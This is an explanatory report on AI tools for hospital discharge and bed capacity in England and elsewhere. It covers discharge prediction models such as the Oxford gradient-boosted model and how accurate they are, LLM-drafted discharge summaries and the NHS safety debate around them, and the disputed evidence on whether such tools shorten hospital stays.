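# AI decision support for hospital discharge and bed capacity: the evidence on safety, error and patient flow

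## Hospital discharge, bed capacity and the three kinds of AI tool

Hospital discharge is the process by which a patient leaves hospital for home, a rehabilitation bed or a care home. It also determines how many beds a hospital can offer, since a nearly full hospital can admit a new patient only when another leaves. Hospitals now use three kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) tool to manage discharge and bed capacity. Discharge prediction models estimate which patients will leave and when. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, draft discharge summaries. Patients and their next clinicians use these summaries to learn what happened in hospital and what must happen next. Forecasting systems and command centres warn staff of congestion before beds run out. These tools are called decision support because staff still make the decisions.

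Patients filled an average of 92% of the roughly 103,000 general and acute beds in England's National Health Service (NHS) in 2025-26, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the emergency doctors' professional body, puts the level that supports patient safety at 85%. A delay day is a day that a patient spends in hospital after being declared medically fit to leave. English hospitals with a major emergency department recorded 408,350 delay days in April 2026, which was 14.7% of all the days patients spent in their beds and equivalent to about 13,600 beds on any given day. The Nuffield Trust's *Delayed discharges from hospital* (2026), a running count by a health think tank, gives a similar figure of 13,704 delayed patients a day in August.

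### One patient, from admission to departure

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who lives alone comes by ambulance to accident and emergency (A&E, the British name for the emergency department) with pneumonia and is admitted. Under the model published in July 2026 by NHS England, the body that leads the health service, staff start planning her discharge immediately. A senior doctor reviews her within 6 hours by day or 14 overnight. The team sets an expected discharge date and agrees what she must be able to do before she leaves, such as breathe without oxygen and get to the bathroom on her own. Every day after that, including weekends, the ward team should know whether she still needs care that only a hospital bed can provide, where she will go if she does not, and what is stopping her from leaving that day. NHS England acknowledges that hospitals do this unevenly.

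Clinicians in English hospitals decide whether a patient is fit to leave using the "criteria to reside", a list of eleven reasons for being in an acute bed, including oxygen therapy, intravenous fluids, intensive care and recent surgery. NHS England's *Acute discharge situation report*, which sets the rules for reporting delays, defines the discharge ready date as the day on which the team finds that a patient meets none of these criteria. Delay days are counted from that date, so if a patient's last blood test comes back on Friday evening and nobody senior looks at it until Monday, the weekend adds to her length of stay (the time from admission to discharge) but may never be recorded as a delay. Partly to avoid such waits, NHS England wants nurses and therapists to discharge patients who have met their agreed criteria without a further signature from a doctor.

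She then needs medicines to take home. A clinician has to prescribe them and the pharmacy has to dispense them, and either step can delay her. She also needs her discharge summary. Under the PRSB's *Transfer of Care*, a national standard for these documents, the summary records her diagnoses, medications, procedures and allergies, and goes to her GP (family doctor) and to any care home or community service that will look after her. Best practice is to give her a copy too. Nobody can tell from the national figures how often the summary delays a discharge, because NHS England records medicines, letters and other discharge paperwork under one delay code and, as the National Audit Office points out, has national data on the reasons for delay only for people who have been in hospital for seven days or more.

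Transport is next. If she cannot travel by car, the ward books a patient transport vehicle and waits for it. The official delay codes also cover delays because a family or care home will not take a patient late in the day, or because a care provider accepts nobody at weekends. So tablets that reach the ward at five o'clock instead of two can keep her in hospital another night, or another three on a Friday. NHS England recommends that staff do these jobs in parallel and before the day of discharge.

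The care she needs after hospital may matter more than any of this. English guidance sorts discharges into four pathways, numbered 0 to 3: home with no new support, home with new support, a short-term rehabilitation bed, and (rarely) a new care-home place. The ward can arrange a pathway 0 discharge by itself. For the rest, a team called a care transfer hub has to find the service, and the delay codes distinguish between arrangements still under way and services with no room. The Nuffield Trust reports that lack of room was the leading cause of delay from January to August 2026 among patients who had been in hospital for at least a week, affecting nearly 3,740 of them a week. Software can prompt staff to ask for a care-home place sooner, but it cannot create more places. If the home she prefers is full, she has no right to wait for it in a hospital bed. Under the government's *Hospital discharge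 and community support guidance* (2024), staff should offer her an alternative in the meantime.

### How a late departure leads to boarding

Someone else needs her bed. Suppose the A&E doctors decide at eleven in the morning to admit a man to her ward. If she left at ten, staff can clean the bed and he may be in it by noon, but if she leaves at six in the evening, he spends the day in A&E. Keeping an admitted patient in A&E because no ward bed is free is called boarding. While he waits, he takes up space and nursing time that the next arrival needs, so that person waits longer too, and ambulance crews may have to wait to hand over their patients.

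The National Audit Office describes delays as working backwards through a hospital, from the wards to the waiting room. In England the visible sign is "corridor care". In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors in any 24 hours, and another 669 in ward corridors. Both the number and the timing of discharges matter. A hospital can discharge as many people as it admits and still have admitted patients waiting for beds every afternoon, if demand starts at 11am and beds come free at 6pm. Freeing a bed earlier does not always shorten the queue, because other patients may quickly take up the space.

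### What each tool does

A discharge prediction model uses data from the electronic patient record to estimate the probability that a patient will leave within a set time, such as 24 hours. *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* (Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel, 2024) covers 101 papers whose models forecast the time, number or destination of discharges. Age, other illnesses, mobility and support at home recur as predictors of destination. At Oxford University Hospitals, Bishop, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *Improving patient flow during infectious disease outbreaks using machine learning*, built separate models for planned and emergency admissions that rank patients by their readiness to leave within 24 hours. A ward team can use this ranking at its morning meeting to decide whose medication to order first. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge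 using machine learning* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also predicts discharges across a whole hospital, which helps bed managers estimate how many beds will become free the next day.

If the model misses the woman with pneumonia, nobody orders her medicines early and she goes home some hours later than she could have. If it flags her wrongly, the pharmacy prepares medicines for a patient who is staying and the bed manager promises a bed that doesn't become free. The danger is that a doctor relies on the wrong flag and sends her home too soon. A subtler problem is that a model fitted to past departures predicts when similar patients left, delays included, rather than when they could have left. If people who live alone have tended to wait four extra days for a carer, the model may correctly forecast the same wait for her, and the ward may plan around that wait instead of trying to shorten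 it.

Summary-drafting tools work on text. NHS England has one, which clinicians at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London have helped to design and test. According to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, the tool uses the patient's hospital record, including symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. It produces a first draft of the narrative part of the discharge summary. Hospital staff demonstrated the tool in April 2026 to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), a panel that scrutinises its data projects. The clinician reads the notes and the draft, edits the text and signs it off. The clinician still manually writes the changes to the patient's medication, what staff have told her in person, and the advice on what to do if she gets worse.

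The patient and her GP act on the discharge summary, but the GP was not on the ward, so mistakes surface late. If the summary omits a blood test that is due, the GP does not order it, and any harm may appear weeks later with nothing to connect it to the draft. The clinician's review is meant to catch such omissions, but it can miss them if automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) has set in.

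Congestion forecasting predicts how many patients will arrive or leave, rather than what will happen to each one. *Machine learning in patient flow* (El-Bouri, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes models that predict emergency admissions by the day, week or month. These models use little more than the day of the week, public holidays and recent numbers, because the hospital knows nothing yet about people who have not arrived. Managers use the forecasts to increase or reduce staffing and equipment. They can also plan around forecasts of discharges. *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an American hospital that knows its discharge numbers in advance could reduce boarding by transferring simpler cases to neighbouring hospitals.

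A command centre is a central room or team that uses live hospital data to direct beds, transfers and discharges. Some include forecasts. *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the one at Humber River Hospital in Toronto, which has 722 acute beds. A video wall there displays patient flow, bed capacity and warnings of possible harm, along with predictions meant to let staff step in early. Command centres are modelled on mission control in spaceflight, but *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre* acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because health care extends beyond the hospital and the system being controlled is made up of people. Errors at this level affect many patients at once. A forecast that is too low leaves the hospital short of nurses and extra beds on the day the patients come, while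 one that is too high can lead managers to postpone planned operations to make room for emergencies that never arrive.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients at 8 a.m., and 20 of them will leave in the next 24 hours. A model flags 25 patients as likely to leave in that time, and 15 of them do. Its sensitivity, the share of actual discharges that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who leave in the predicted period, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure here, because predicting that nobody will leave would be correct for 80 of the 100 patients.

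Staff can trade sensitivity against positive predictive value by changing the probability at which the model flags a patient. With a lower threshold, it might flag 45 patients and catch 18 of the 20, which raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts positive predictive value to 40%. That could be good enough for ordering tablets early but not for promising beds, because 27 of the 45 flags would be wrong.

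AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who leaves above a randomly chosen patient who stays. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold used to predict who will leave. If 20 patients leave and 80 stay, there are 1,600 pairs of one who leaves and one who stays. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient who leaves has the higher score in 1,360 of those pairs.

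Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about seven of every ten patients given a 70% chance of leaving will leave. A model can have a good AUROC but poor calibration. Halving every probability, for example, leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a bed manager who adds up the probabilities to estimate tomorrow's free beds would get 10 instead of the correct 20.

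A discharge summary is judged against the patient's record. Suppose the woman's kidney function fell during her infection, and her record includes a request for her GP to repeat a blood test in a week.

- An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that the summary leaves out. The draft has nothing about the test.
- An inaccuracy is a statement that misreports the record. The draft puts the test in a month's time.
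- A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the record. The draft has a kidney specialist visiting her, and no such visit appears anywhere in her notes.

Omissions are probably the hardest to catch on a read-through, since every sentence on the page can be true.

### What different study designs can show

In a retrospective test, researchers run a model on old records whose outcomes they already know. This can show how accurate the predictions would have been, but not whether staff would have acted on them or whether anyone would have gone home sooner. A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after a change. Without a control group, it cannot separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. If the average stay was already falling by a tenth of a day each month when the hospital introduced the tool, the tool will appear to have caused a fall that would have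 happened anyway. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* uses an interrupted time series, which accounts for existing trends by using many measurements from before and after the change and testing whether the level or trend shifts when the tool comes in. The result can still be misleading if the hospital opened a new ward in the same month. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which patients, wards or hospitals get the tool, so other differences tend to even out. A gap in outcomes larger than chance would produce is then good evidence that the tool caused it, at least in the places that took part.

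## Three views of what these tools can be trusted to do

People who make, use and study these tools disagree about whether hospitals should rely on them yet, and about how much they would achieve if they worked. Ministers and the teams behind England's drafting tool want hospitals to use it now, provided a clinician checks and signs every summary. Doctors' organisations want independent proof that it is safe before its use spreads. Some health-policy researchers doubt that accurate software will get patients home any sooner, a view compatible with either of the others.

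Much of the British argument is about the tool that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has developed with NHS England. The argument has taken place in NHS England's Check and Challenge Group, whose members include patient charities, doctors' organisations and data watchdogs. The group's minutes give members' organisations but not their names. A remark by "a member from the British Medical Association" comes from one representative and may not be the association's policy.

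### Use drafts now, with a clinician signing off

The UK government's case for AI drafting starts with the faults of the present system. Its August 2025 press release, *AI to cut paperwork to free up doctors’ time for patients*, described patients waiting on wards for hours until doctors busy with urgent cases could fill in their discharge forms. It added that these forms sometimes misreport patients' treatment or changes to their medication. On this view, a hospital that turns down AI drafts is choosing to keep those delays and errors. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said the tool would cut doctors' paperwork, get people home faster and free up beds.

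The people building the tool make a more modest case. In April 2026 they gave the Check and Challenge Group three targets: less time spent writing, better and more consistent information for patients and GPs, and more timely discharge. Chelsea and Westminster's team reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no clinical safety issues so far. NHS England's programme team said that finishing summaries sooner may help patients leave earlier, but that this was "not yet evidenced". EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that Jonathan Orritt, who helps lead AI delivery at NHS England, presented the tool at a trade show later that month mainly as a way to improve quality and consistency.

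Supporters argue that these tools are safe because clinicians remain in charge. Chelsea and Westminster's clinicians say they have led the project from the start, and they regard drafting as administrative work that leaves clinical decisions to the doctor. The doctor who signs the draft remains accountable for it. The UK government also says clinicians keep final control over the content.

A member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, made what may be the best argument for moving quickly. Clinicians can already paste notes into a public chatbot, which the member considered riskier than a tool the NHS controls, so the member argued that NHS England should also weigh the risks of not deploying. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on how many staff use unapproved tools and how many would switch, and nobody at the meeting gave a figure for either.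 It also supports offering staff some approved tool, which is compatible with testing that tool rigorously.

Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, welcomed the tool in Digital Health News' *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters* (2025), but said staff need enough time to obtain consent and verify accuracy. Checking would therefore use some of the time saved on drafting.

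### Prove that the tool is safe first

NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) records the group's critical response to a demonstration of the tool in September 2025. The Federated Data Platform (FDP) is the NHS data system that hosts the tool. Members warned that a draft could lose clinically relevant information and so affect later care. A GP was particularly uneasy about the tool's classification as a class 1 medical device. Others asked whether testing an unfinished tool on patients' records counts as direct care, and whether patients would reasonably expect it.

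Members also cited motions that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union and professional body, had passed five days earlier. The motions call for clear labels on AI-generated records, explicit patient consent and an identifier for reporting incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. The programme team replied that the tool supports clinical judgement, that several validation steps guard against lost information, and that the team was exploring ways to trace the AI's part in a document. The chair was worried about the people using the tool, and about corners being cut under pressure. The group asked for more evidence of safety before any further deployment.

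In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), Victoria Tzortziou Brown, chair of the Royal College of GPs, says the college wants an independent evaluation showing that any AI discharge summary tool is "at least as safe and effective as current discharge summary processes" before a wider rollout. The college also wants real-world tests in varied settings, including high-pressure ones, and full publication of the findings.

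These requests are reasonable, because the favourable results presented to the group came from the hospital that developed the tool, and a doctor with eight patients to discharge before lunch may check a draft less carefully than one taking part in a study. But the college's standard, like the government's, is the present system rather than perfection.

A BMA spokesperson told Digital Health News that the association had received assurances about human sign-off but remained concerned about the speed of implementation while the risks had not been fully explored. In April 2026 a BMA member asked how a general-purpose language model could be suitable at all for a document that trained clinicians normally write. The hospital's team answered that clinicians had designed and tested the product, and repeated that it only does administrative drafting.

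Proponents of these views disagree partly about whether drafting a discharge summary is administrative work. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) argues that these documents combine a summary of evidence already in the record with material that requires clinical inference and planning at the time of discharge. NHS England's tool leaves some of the latter, such as medication changes, to the doctor. But the model still selects which events of a two-week stay to include in the first draft for the GP, so the final summary depends a good deal on how carefully the doctor checks that draft.

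A member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on confidential health data, feared that clinicians would scrutinise drafts less as they got used to the tool. The programme team accepted this as a known risk and promised continued monitoring, audits of samples over time, and extra controls where review times or editing habits look unsafe. A doctor who approves three pages in ten seconds would presumably trigger these controls, but one who scrolls slowly without paying attention probably would not. By June 2026, according to NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), staff had used a simulated tool and synthetic data to develop a monitoring framework that combines automated measures with human review. This is useful preparation, but it cannot show how tired doctors behave with real patients.

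The group also struggled to get clear answers about data. In February 2026 a BMA representative asked whether patients would understand that AI developers might use their live records, and the chair wanted absolute clarity on whether developers had ever done so. NHS England agreed to invite the hospital to explain. In April the team said that the tool uses commercial models already trained elsewhere, does not train on patient data, and leaves no patient information with the models. That answer covers training but not validation, a separate use of data that members had asked about in September.

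The tool's data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of privacy risks, was still unfinished in January, when NHS England (2026) blamed the delay on the project's complexity and pressure on staff over Christmas. In April the programme team said it could not finalise the assessment until the product reached the pilot stage. This seems inconsistent with reports that Chelsea and Westminster had been using the tool since the previous August, although the hospital may have had its own assessment.

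These complaints draw on a comparison with medicines. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, an opinion piece about the wider £10bn AI programme, points out that new drugs go through regulatory approval and an assessment of their value, and that the NHS expects randomised trials before it adopts them widely. Critics of the discharge tool want someone other than its developers to test it and publish the results, though not all of them have asked for a randomised trial.

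### Accurate tools may not move patients

A tool can work as designed without getting patients home sooner. Suppose a model correctly predicts on Thursday that a man will be well enough to leave on Friday. The ward orders his tablets early, and a doctor signs an excellent AI-drafted summary by nine in the morning. If the home-care agency cannot start until Monday, he still stays for the weekend. A prediction helps only if someone can act on it and that action removes the cause of the delay.

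*Delayed discharges*, an analysis by the King's Fund, a health think tank, gives a sense of how often hospitals could do that by themselves. On an average day in March 2025, 9,309 patients who had been in English hospitals for at least 14 days were waiting to leave.

| Recorded cause of delay | Patients per day |
|---|---|
| Capacity: the service the patient needs has no room | 3,203 |
| Interface: transfer plans under way but unfinished | 2,639 |
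| Hospital process, such as medicines or transport | 1,754 |
| Care transfer hub, most often because nobody has settled the destination | 1,200 |
| Wellbeing concerns, such as a family's doubts | 514 |

Only the hospital-process delays, 19% of the total, are within the hospital's control. Tools that eliminated all of them would still leave four in five of these patients waiting. The figure probably understates how much the tools could help other patients, because it leaves out everyone with a shorter stay, and a wait of a few hours for paperwork may never count as a delay day. The government complains about those shorter waits in its press release.

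The King's Fund could attribute only 12% of discharge delays to social care with certainty, because NHS England stopped separating health from social care causes in 2020 and many rehabilitation services involve both. The Nuffield Trust attributes delays to both slow hospital processes and limited capacity outside hospital. Better software could plausibly help with the slow processes.

The sharpest dispute so far is over OPTICA, another product on the Federated Data Platform. It shows staff which patients are waiting to leave and what tasks remain, so its use tests whether better information speeds up discharge but provides little evidence about the accuracy of predictions. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* reports that after hospitals introduced it, average delay days fell by 14.9% among patients staying more than seven days. In July 2026, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the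 Health Foundation, an independent health charity, wrote to the statistics regulator that the charity's analysts had compared NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) that used OPTICA with trusts that did not, and had found no meaningful difference in delays (Health Foundation, 2026).

Trusts with OPTICA were already improving before they adopted it, and they continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards. A case study on NHS England's website claimed a 37% reduction in monthly delay days for patients staying more than 21 days at the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust, but the Health Foundation found a marked deterioration there. Dixon said that staff may value OPTICA and that it may bring other benefits.

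NHS England's defence, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, is that the two analyses covered different patients. The Health Foundation included all patients, while NHS England included only those staying more than seven days, for whom it intends the tool. This could explain part of the gap if gains among long-stay patients disappear in the average for all patients. But NHS England's figure is a before-and-after comparison, while the Health Foundation at least had a control group. NHS England has since added warnings about causality to its website and made OPTICA a priority for a national evaluation by Imperial College.

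Time saved on paperwork raises the same problem. In a separate study based on a survey of clinical staff and interviews with experts, the Health Foundation argues that the NHS must plan how to use the time that technology frees if it wants the full gain in productivity. A clinician who saves ten minutes on a discharge summary might use them to help the next patient waiting to leave, which is likely to free a bed, or to take a break, which could be worthwhile but probably won't free one.

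Hospitals can try to link the tool's predictions to action. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), teams at Hartford HealthCare, an American hospital group, compare the discharge date a doctor expects with the one a model predicts. When the dates differ, they discuss what is holding the patient back and whether they can change it.

### Where they agree

None of these people proposes letting software discharge patients or send out summaries that no clinician has read. They also agree, more or less openly, that present practice is poor. Anna Steere, head of Understanding Patient Data, which works on public trust in the use of health records, said the tool could be "a pragmatic step forward" in a system that already needs significant improvement. She also warned that clinicians could miss mistakes if they stop checking carefully. The National Data Guardian's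 office fears something similar, and the programme team concedes a similar risk.

There is less disagreement about patient flow than the ministerial statements suggest. NHS England's team says it has not yet shown earlier discharge. NHS England also accepts, in its discharge model, that patients who need support after hospital depend on councils, social care, housing and voluntary groups. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating healthcare AI, so it has not rejected tighter oversight either.

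### What would change their minds

Five questions of fact divide them.

1. How accurate are the predictions? A useful model has to tell staff something they do not already know. If the nurse in charge can name tomorrow's departures at the morning meeting, a model that names the same people adds little, however high its AUROC.

2. Do the tools shorten stays? Good evidence here would do most to win over those who doubt the effect on flow, and it needs a comparison group, as the OPTICA dispute shows. It is scarce for forecasting too: most of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review, only developed or validated models on past data.

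3. Do AI drafts contain more errors than doctors' summaries, or worse ones? Studies point in different directions. In London, reviewers preferred AI drafts and saw less potential for harm in them, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. In the Netherlands, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found AI versions less complete and about equally correct.

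4. How reliably do clinicians catch the errors? This can reverse the answer to the previous question. Suppose doctors writing alone leave 10 serious errors in every 100 summaries, and AI drafts start with 20. If reviewers catch 70% of those, 6 reach the GP and the AI-assisted summaries are safer. If familiarity cuts the catch rate to 40%, 12 get through and they are more dangerous, although the model has not changed. The government's case needs something like the first catch rate to last for years.

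5. Do gains spread beyond the place that reports them? In June 2026 members of the Check and Challenge Group asked why the benefits reported for the Federated Data Platform were concentrated in a small number of organisations. NHS England replied that its data come from a national cohort and agreed to do more work on comparisons over time. A keen hospital with clinicians who helped design a tool may get results that a reluctant one cannot. Even within the keen hospital, a bed freed on one ward reduces boarding only if a waiting patient can use it.

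## How accurately models predict who will leave hospital

The best-tested models for a whole hospital identify about six in ten patients who will leave in the next 24 hours, and just over half of those they flag do leave. They are much better at predicting how many patients will leave than which ones. Wei and colleagues showed both in 2024 with their model for Oxford University Hospitals, a group of four teaching hospitals with about 1,100 beds.

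### How the Oxford model works

The study used three years of adult admissions, from February 2017 to January 2020, excluding maternity and day-case patients. Each patient has one record for every day in hospital, containing the data in the electronic system at noon, when most ward rounds have finished. The record is labelled "yes" if the patient had left by noon the next day and "no" otherwise. If the woman with pneumonia arrives on Monday morning and leaves at 3pm on Thursday, her records for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are labelled "no" and her record for Thursday is labelled "yes". There were 809,279 records for emergency patients, of which 17.5% were labelled "yes".

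Each record began with 1,152 features, or facts about the patient and the hospital. Some were test results, and others counted how many tests the patient had had, since doctors order more when they are worried. The researchers ranked the features by usefulness and kept the top 200, because accuracy stopped improving at about that point and training took a fifth of the time. For emergency patients, the most informative feature was the number of oral medicines in the last 24 hours. The next four were whether the patient had just finished a course of antibiotics, hours since admission, how much past stays on the ward had varied, and whether the patient was getting antibiotics through a drip. A switch from a drip to tablets usually means the patient is getting better.

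The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts records with a series of questions, such as whether the patient had intravenous antibiotics today and whether she has been in hospital for more than 48 hours. One small tree predicts poorly, so the algorithm builds more trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the previous ones, and adds up their outputs. Wei and colleagues built separate models for planned and emergency admissions. They trained the models on the first two years of data and tested them on the third, which is closer to real use than a random split, because a model in use always has to predict for a period later than its training data.

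The trees' raw scores are not reliable probabilities, so the researchers held back a fifth of the training data to calibrate them. For example, if only 30% of patients who scored around 0.5 left hospital, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 30%. The researchers used the same data to choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient, picking the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is a type of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is low if either is low.

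To predict total discharges across all four hospitals, the researchers added up the patients' probabilities of leaving and ignored the flags. Ten patients who each have a 30% chance of leaving add three discharges to the forecast, even if the model flags none of them.

### Why the total is more accurate than the list

On an average day in the test year, 146 emergency patients left. The model's sensitivity was 0.616, so it identified about 90 of them and missed about 56. Its positive predictive value was 0.571, so it listed about 158 patients as leaving, of whom about 68 stayed. This is still far better than guessing, since only about 18% of emergency patients leave on a given day. But a pharmacy that prepared medicines only for the listed patients would prepare them too early for about 68 people and not have them ready for about 56 who left.

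The predicted total was wrong by only 7.2 discharges a day on average, or 4.9%, partly because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Missing 56 people and wrongly flagging 68 leaves a net error of 12. Adding up probabilities is more accurate still, because it doesn't require a yes-or-no prediction for patients who could go either way. If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of leaving, nobody can say which ones will go, but between 16 and 24 will leave on about three days in four, provided the chances are right and the departures are independent.

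An accurate daily total is weak evidence that a model predicts individual discharges well. Wei and colleagues compared their full model, which applied boosted trees to 200 features, with a basic statistical model that used only age, sex, the day of the week and hours since admission. For emergency patients, the full model had an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.708 for the basic one. Its error in the daily total was 4.9%, against 5.8%, a difference of between one and two patients a day. A bed manager who only wants tomorrow's number could therefore get most of the benefit from the basic model, but a ward team deciding whose tablets to order needs the full one. Most of the full model's advantage in AUROC came from its extra data. Giving the statistical model the same 200 features raised its AUROC to 0.813, and switching to boosted trees added the rest.

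Errors cancel less well when there are fewer patients. Planned admissions in Oxford produced only 41 discharges a day, and the error in their predicted total was 8.9%. Acosta-Perez and colleagues found the same pattern in two hospitals in the American Midwest. Their models forecast the number of discharges from counts such as recent departures, time already spent in bed and active discharge orders, without making predictions about individuals. In the 505-bed hospital, forecasts of how many patients would leave between noon and 4 p.m. were off by 11% when made at noon and 16% when made at 8 a.m. In the 56-bed hospital, the errors were 24% and 35%. A simple linear regression did almost as well as a more complex method in the larger hospital.

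Errors also don't cancel out when something affects many patients at once. If snow stops the transport vehicles, nearly every patient predicted to leave stays, so the errors add up and the predicted number of discharges is too high.

### Where the Oxford model weakens

Among emergency admissions, the model was less accurate for patients over 80, those who had already been in hospital for four days or more, trauma and orthopaedic patients, and those transferred from another hospital. In each of these groups, its sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients staying in hospital whom it correctly does not flag) differed from the overall figure by more than ten percentage points. The model performed similarly across sexes, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation, although the hospitals had not recorded ethnicity for 18% of admissions.

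Wei and colleagues attribute the model's weaker predictions for older patients with long stays to gaps in the data. Staff often record how well an older patient can walk or wash only as free text, which the model does not use, and it has no data on whether a care agency has room. These patients are also the most likely to need care arranged outside hospital, so the model is weakest for many of the people whose discharge is delayed longest.

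The model was also less accurate for emergency patients who died in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.762, against 0.862 for those who left alive. The researchers had counted a death as a discharge, because both empty a bed, but the model mostly learned signs of recovery. In *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (2025), Wei, Gay and colleagues later built a separate model for deaths, with an AUROC of 0.92. Models that predicted death and length of stay together were no better overall than separate ones.

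The test may also overstate the model's accuracy. One group of features describes how long past patients with the same diagnosis stayed, and in the Oxford data the diagnosis is a code that staff assign at discharge. The researchers used this code because they did not have the doctors' working diagnosis. On her first day the woman with pneumonia might be "breathless, cause unclear", but the model would already have had her final diagnosis. Diagnosis was not among the five most informative groups of features, so the effect may be small. However, the earlier Oxford model by Bishop and colleagues relied on the same code, and the average past stay for the diagnosis ranked first among its features.

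Accuracy also depends on the time of day. Ward teams would like a list for their morning meeting, but when Wei and colleagues trained and tested the emergency model at 6 a.m., its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.860 at noon. They suggest that the noon model benefits from reviews and tests that staff carry out in the morning. By noon, doctors have already made some of the decisions that the model predicts.

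Models can also lose accuracy when conditions change from those in the training data, a problem called drift. On admissions from February 2021 to January 2022, after the first waves of COVID-19, the unchanged model performed almost as well as before for planned admissions, but for emergencies its sensitivity fell to 0.501 and its positive predictive value to 0.528. With 150 emergency discharges a day, the model identified 75 of those patients, missed 75 and wrongly flagged about 67 others. The error in the predicted daily total of emergency discharges rose from 4.9% to 10.0%, or 15 patients.

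The AUROC fell only from 0.860 to 0.820 over the same period. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen a modest decline while its bed forecast became twice as bad. The model probably lost calibration, which AUROC does not measure. If patients start leaving faster or slower than they did in 2018, a model calibrated to that year will set everyone's chance of discharge too low or too high. Wei and colleagues point to changes in why people were admitted, in hospital capacity and in support outside hospital. Performance declined slowly before the pandemic, when training data that ended a year before the test gave an AUROC only about 1% lower than fresh data. The researchers suggest retraining two or three times a year, which seems sensible but would not protect a hospital in the first weeks of a shock.

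### Results from other hospitals

Wei and colleagues compared their model with earlier ones that cover most of a hospital's patients.

| Hospital and period | Prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, emergency patients, 2019–20 | Leaves within 24 hours | 0.86 |
| Vanderbilt, Tennessee, 2019 | Leaves within 24 hours | 0.92 with staff access logs, 0.86 without |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2017–18 | Leaves within a day | 0.84 |
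| Community hospital in Maryland, 2016–19 | Leaves the same day | 0.80 |
| Same hospital | Leaves by the next day | 0.70 |
| 14 Kaiser Permanente hospitals, California, 2015–17 | Leaves within a day | 0.73 |

These figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because the hospitals have different patients and the researchers excluded different groups. The Vanderbilt model, for instance, covers only each patient's first admission and leaves out anyone who died, which removes many of the cases that are hard to predict.

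It is also the only model in the table that learns from staff behaviour, using access logs that record how often people update, view or print a patient's notes. You Chen, who led the work, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the team had used "a large collection of clinicians' opinions", as reflected in the logs. The logs supply information that nobody has typed into a form, but they also mean that part of the model's advantage comes from signs that staff are already preparing for someone to leave. The discharge orders used in the Midwestern models are a more direct sign of this.

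Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Gokhale, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions*, reviewed 39 studies of tools that predict length of stay, most often whether it will be long. Only two had tested a tool on patients from outside the data used to build it. From those tests, the reviewers estimated that a tool used on a new population could have an AUROC from 0.60 to 0.80, so it might be useful or not much better than chance. Few studies reported calibration, and the reviewers rated the quality of the studies overall as low. The Oxford researchers checked calibration but have tested their model only in Oxford.

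More recently, *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* tested a model pre-trained on American health records in an Italian hospital. The model converts a patient's history into a string of numbers, which a small neural network trained on Italian patients uses to predict length of stay. The median error was 3.0 days. The same kind of network had a median error of 3.1 days when it used simple counts of what was in each record instead of the American model's output, so the pre-training improved accuracy only slightly. Errors were again larger for longer stays.

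Models for a narrow group of patients can do better. *Development and external validation of the NEO-READY model* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting which premature babies in intensive care will leave within five days. The model uses 13 routine measurements and was tested on later patients without readjustment. Premature babies presumably have to reach much the same milestones before they go home, unlike the mix of patients on a general medical ward.

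### Models that read the notes

Much of the information the Oxford model lacks, such as whether a patient can manage the stairs, is in the written notes. Language models can read these notes, but it is less clear whether they extract any new information from them.

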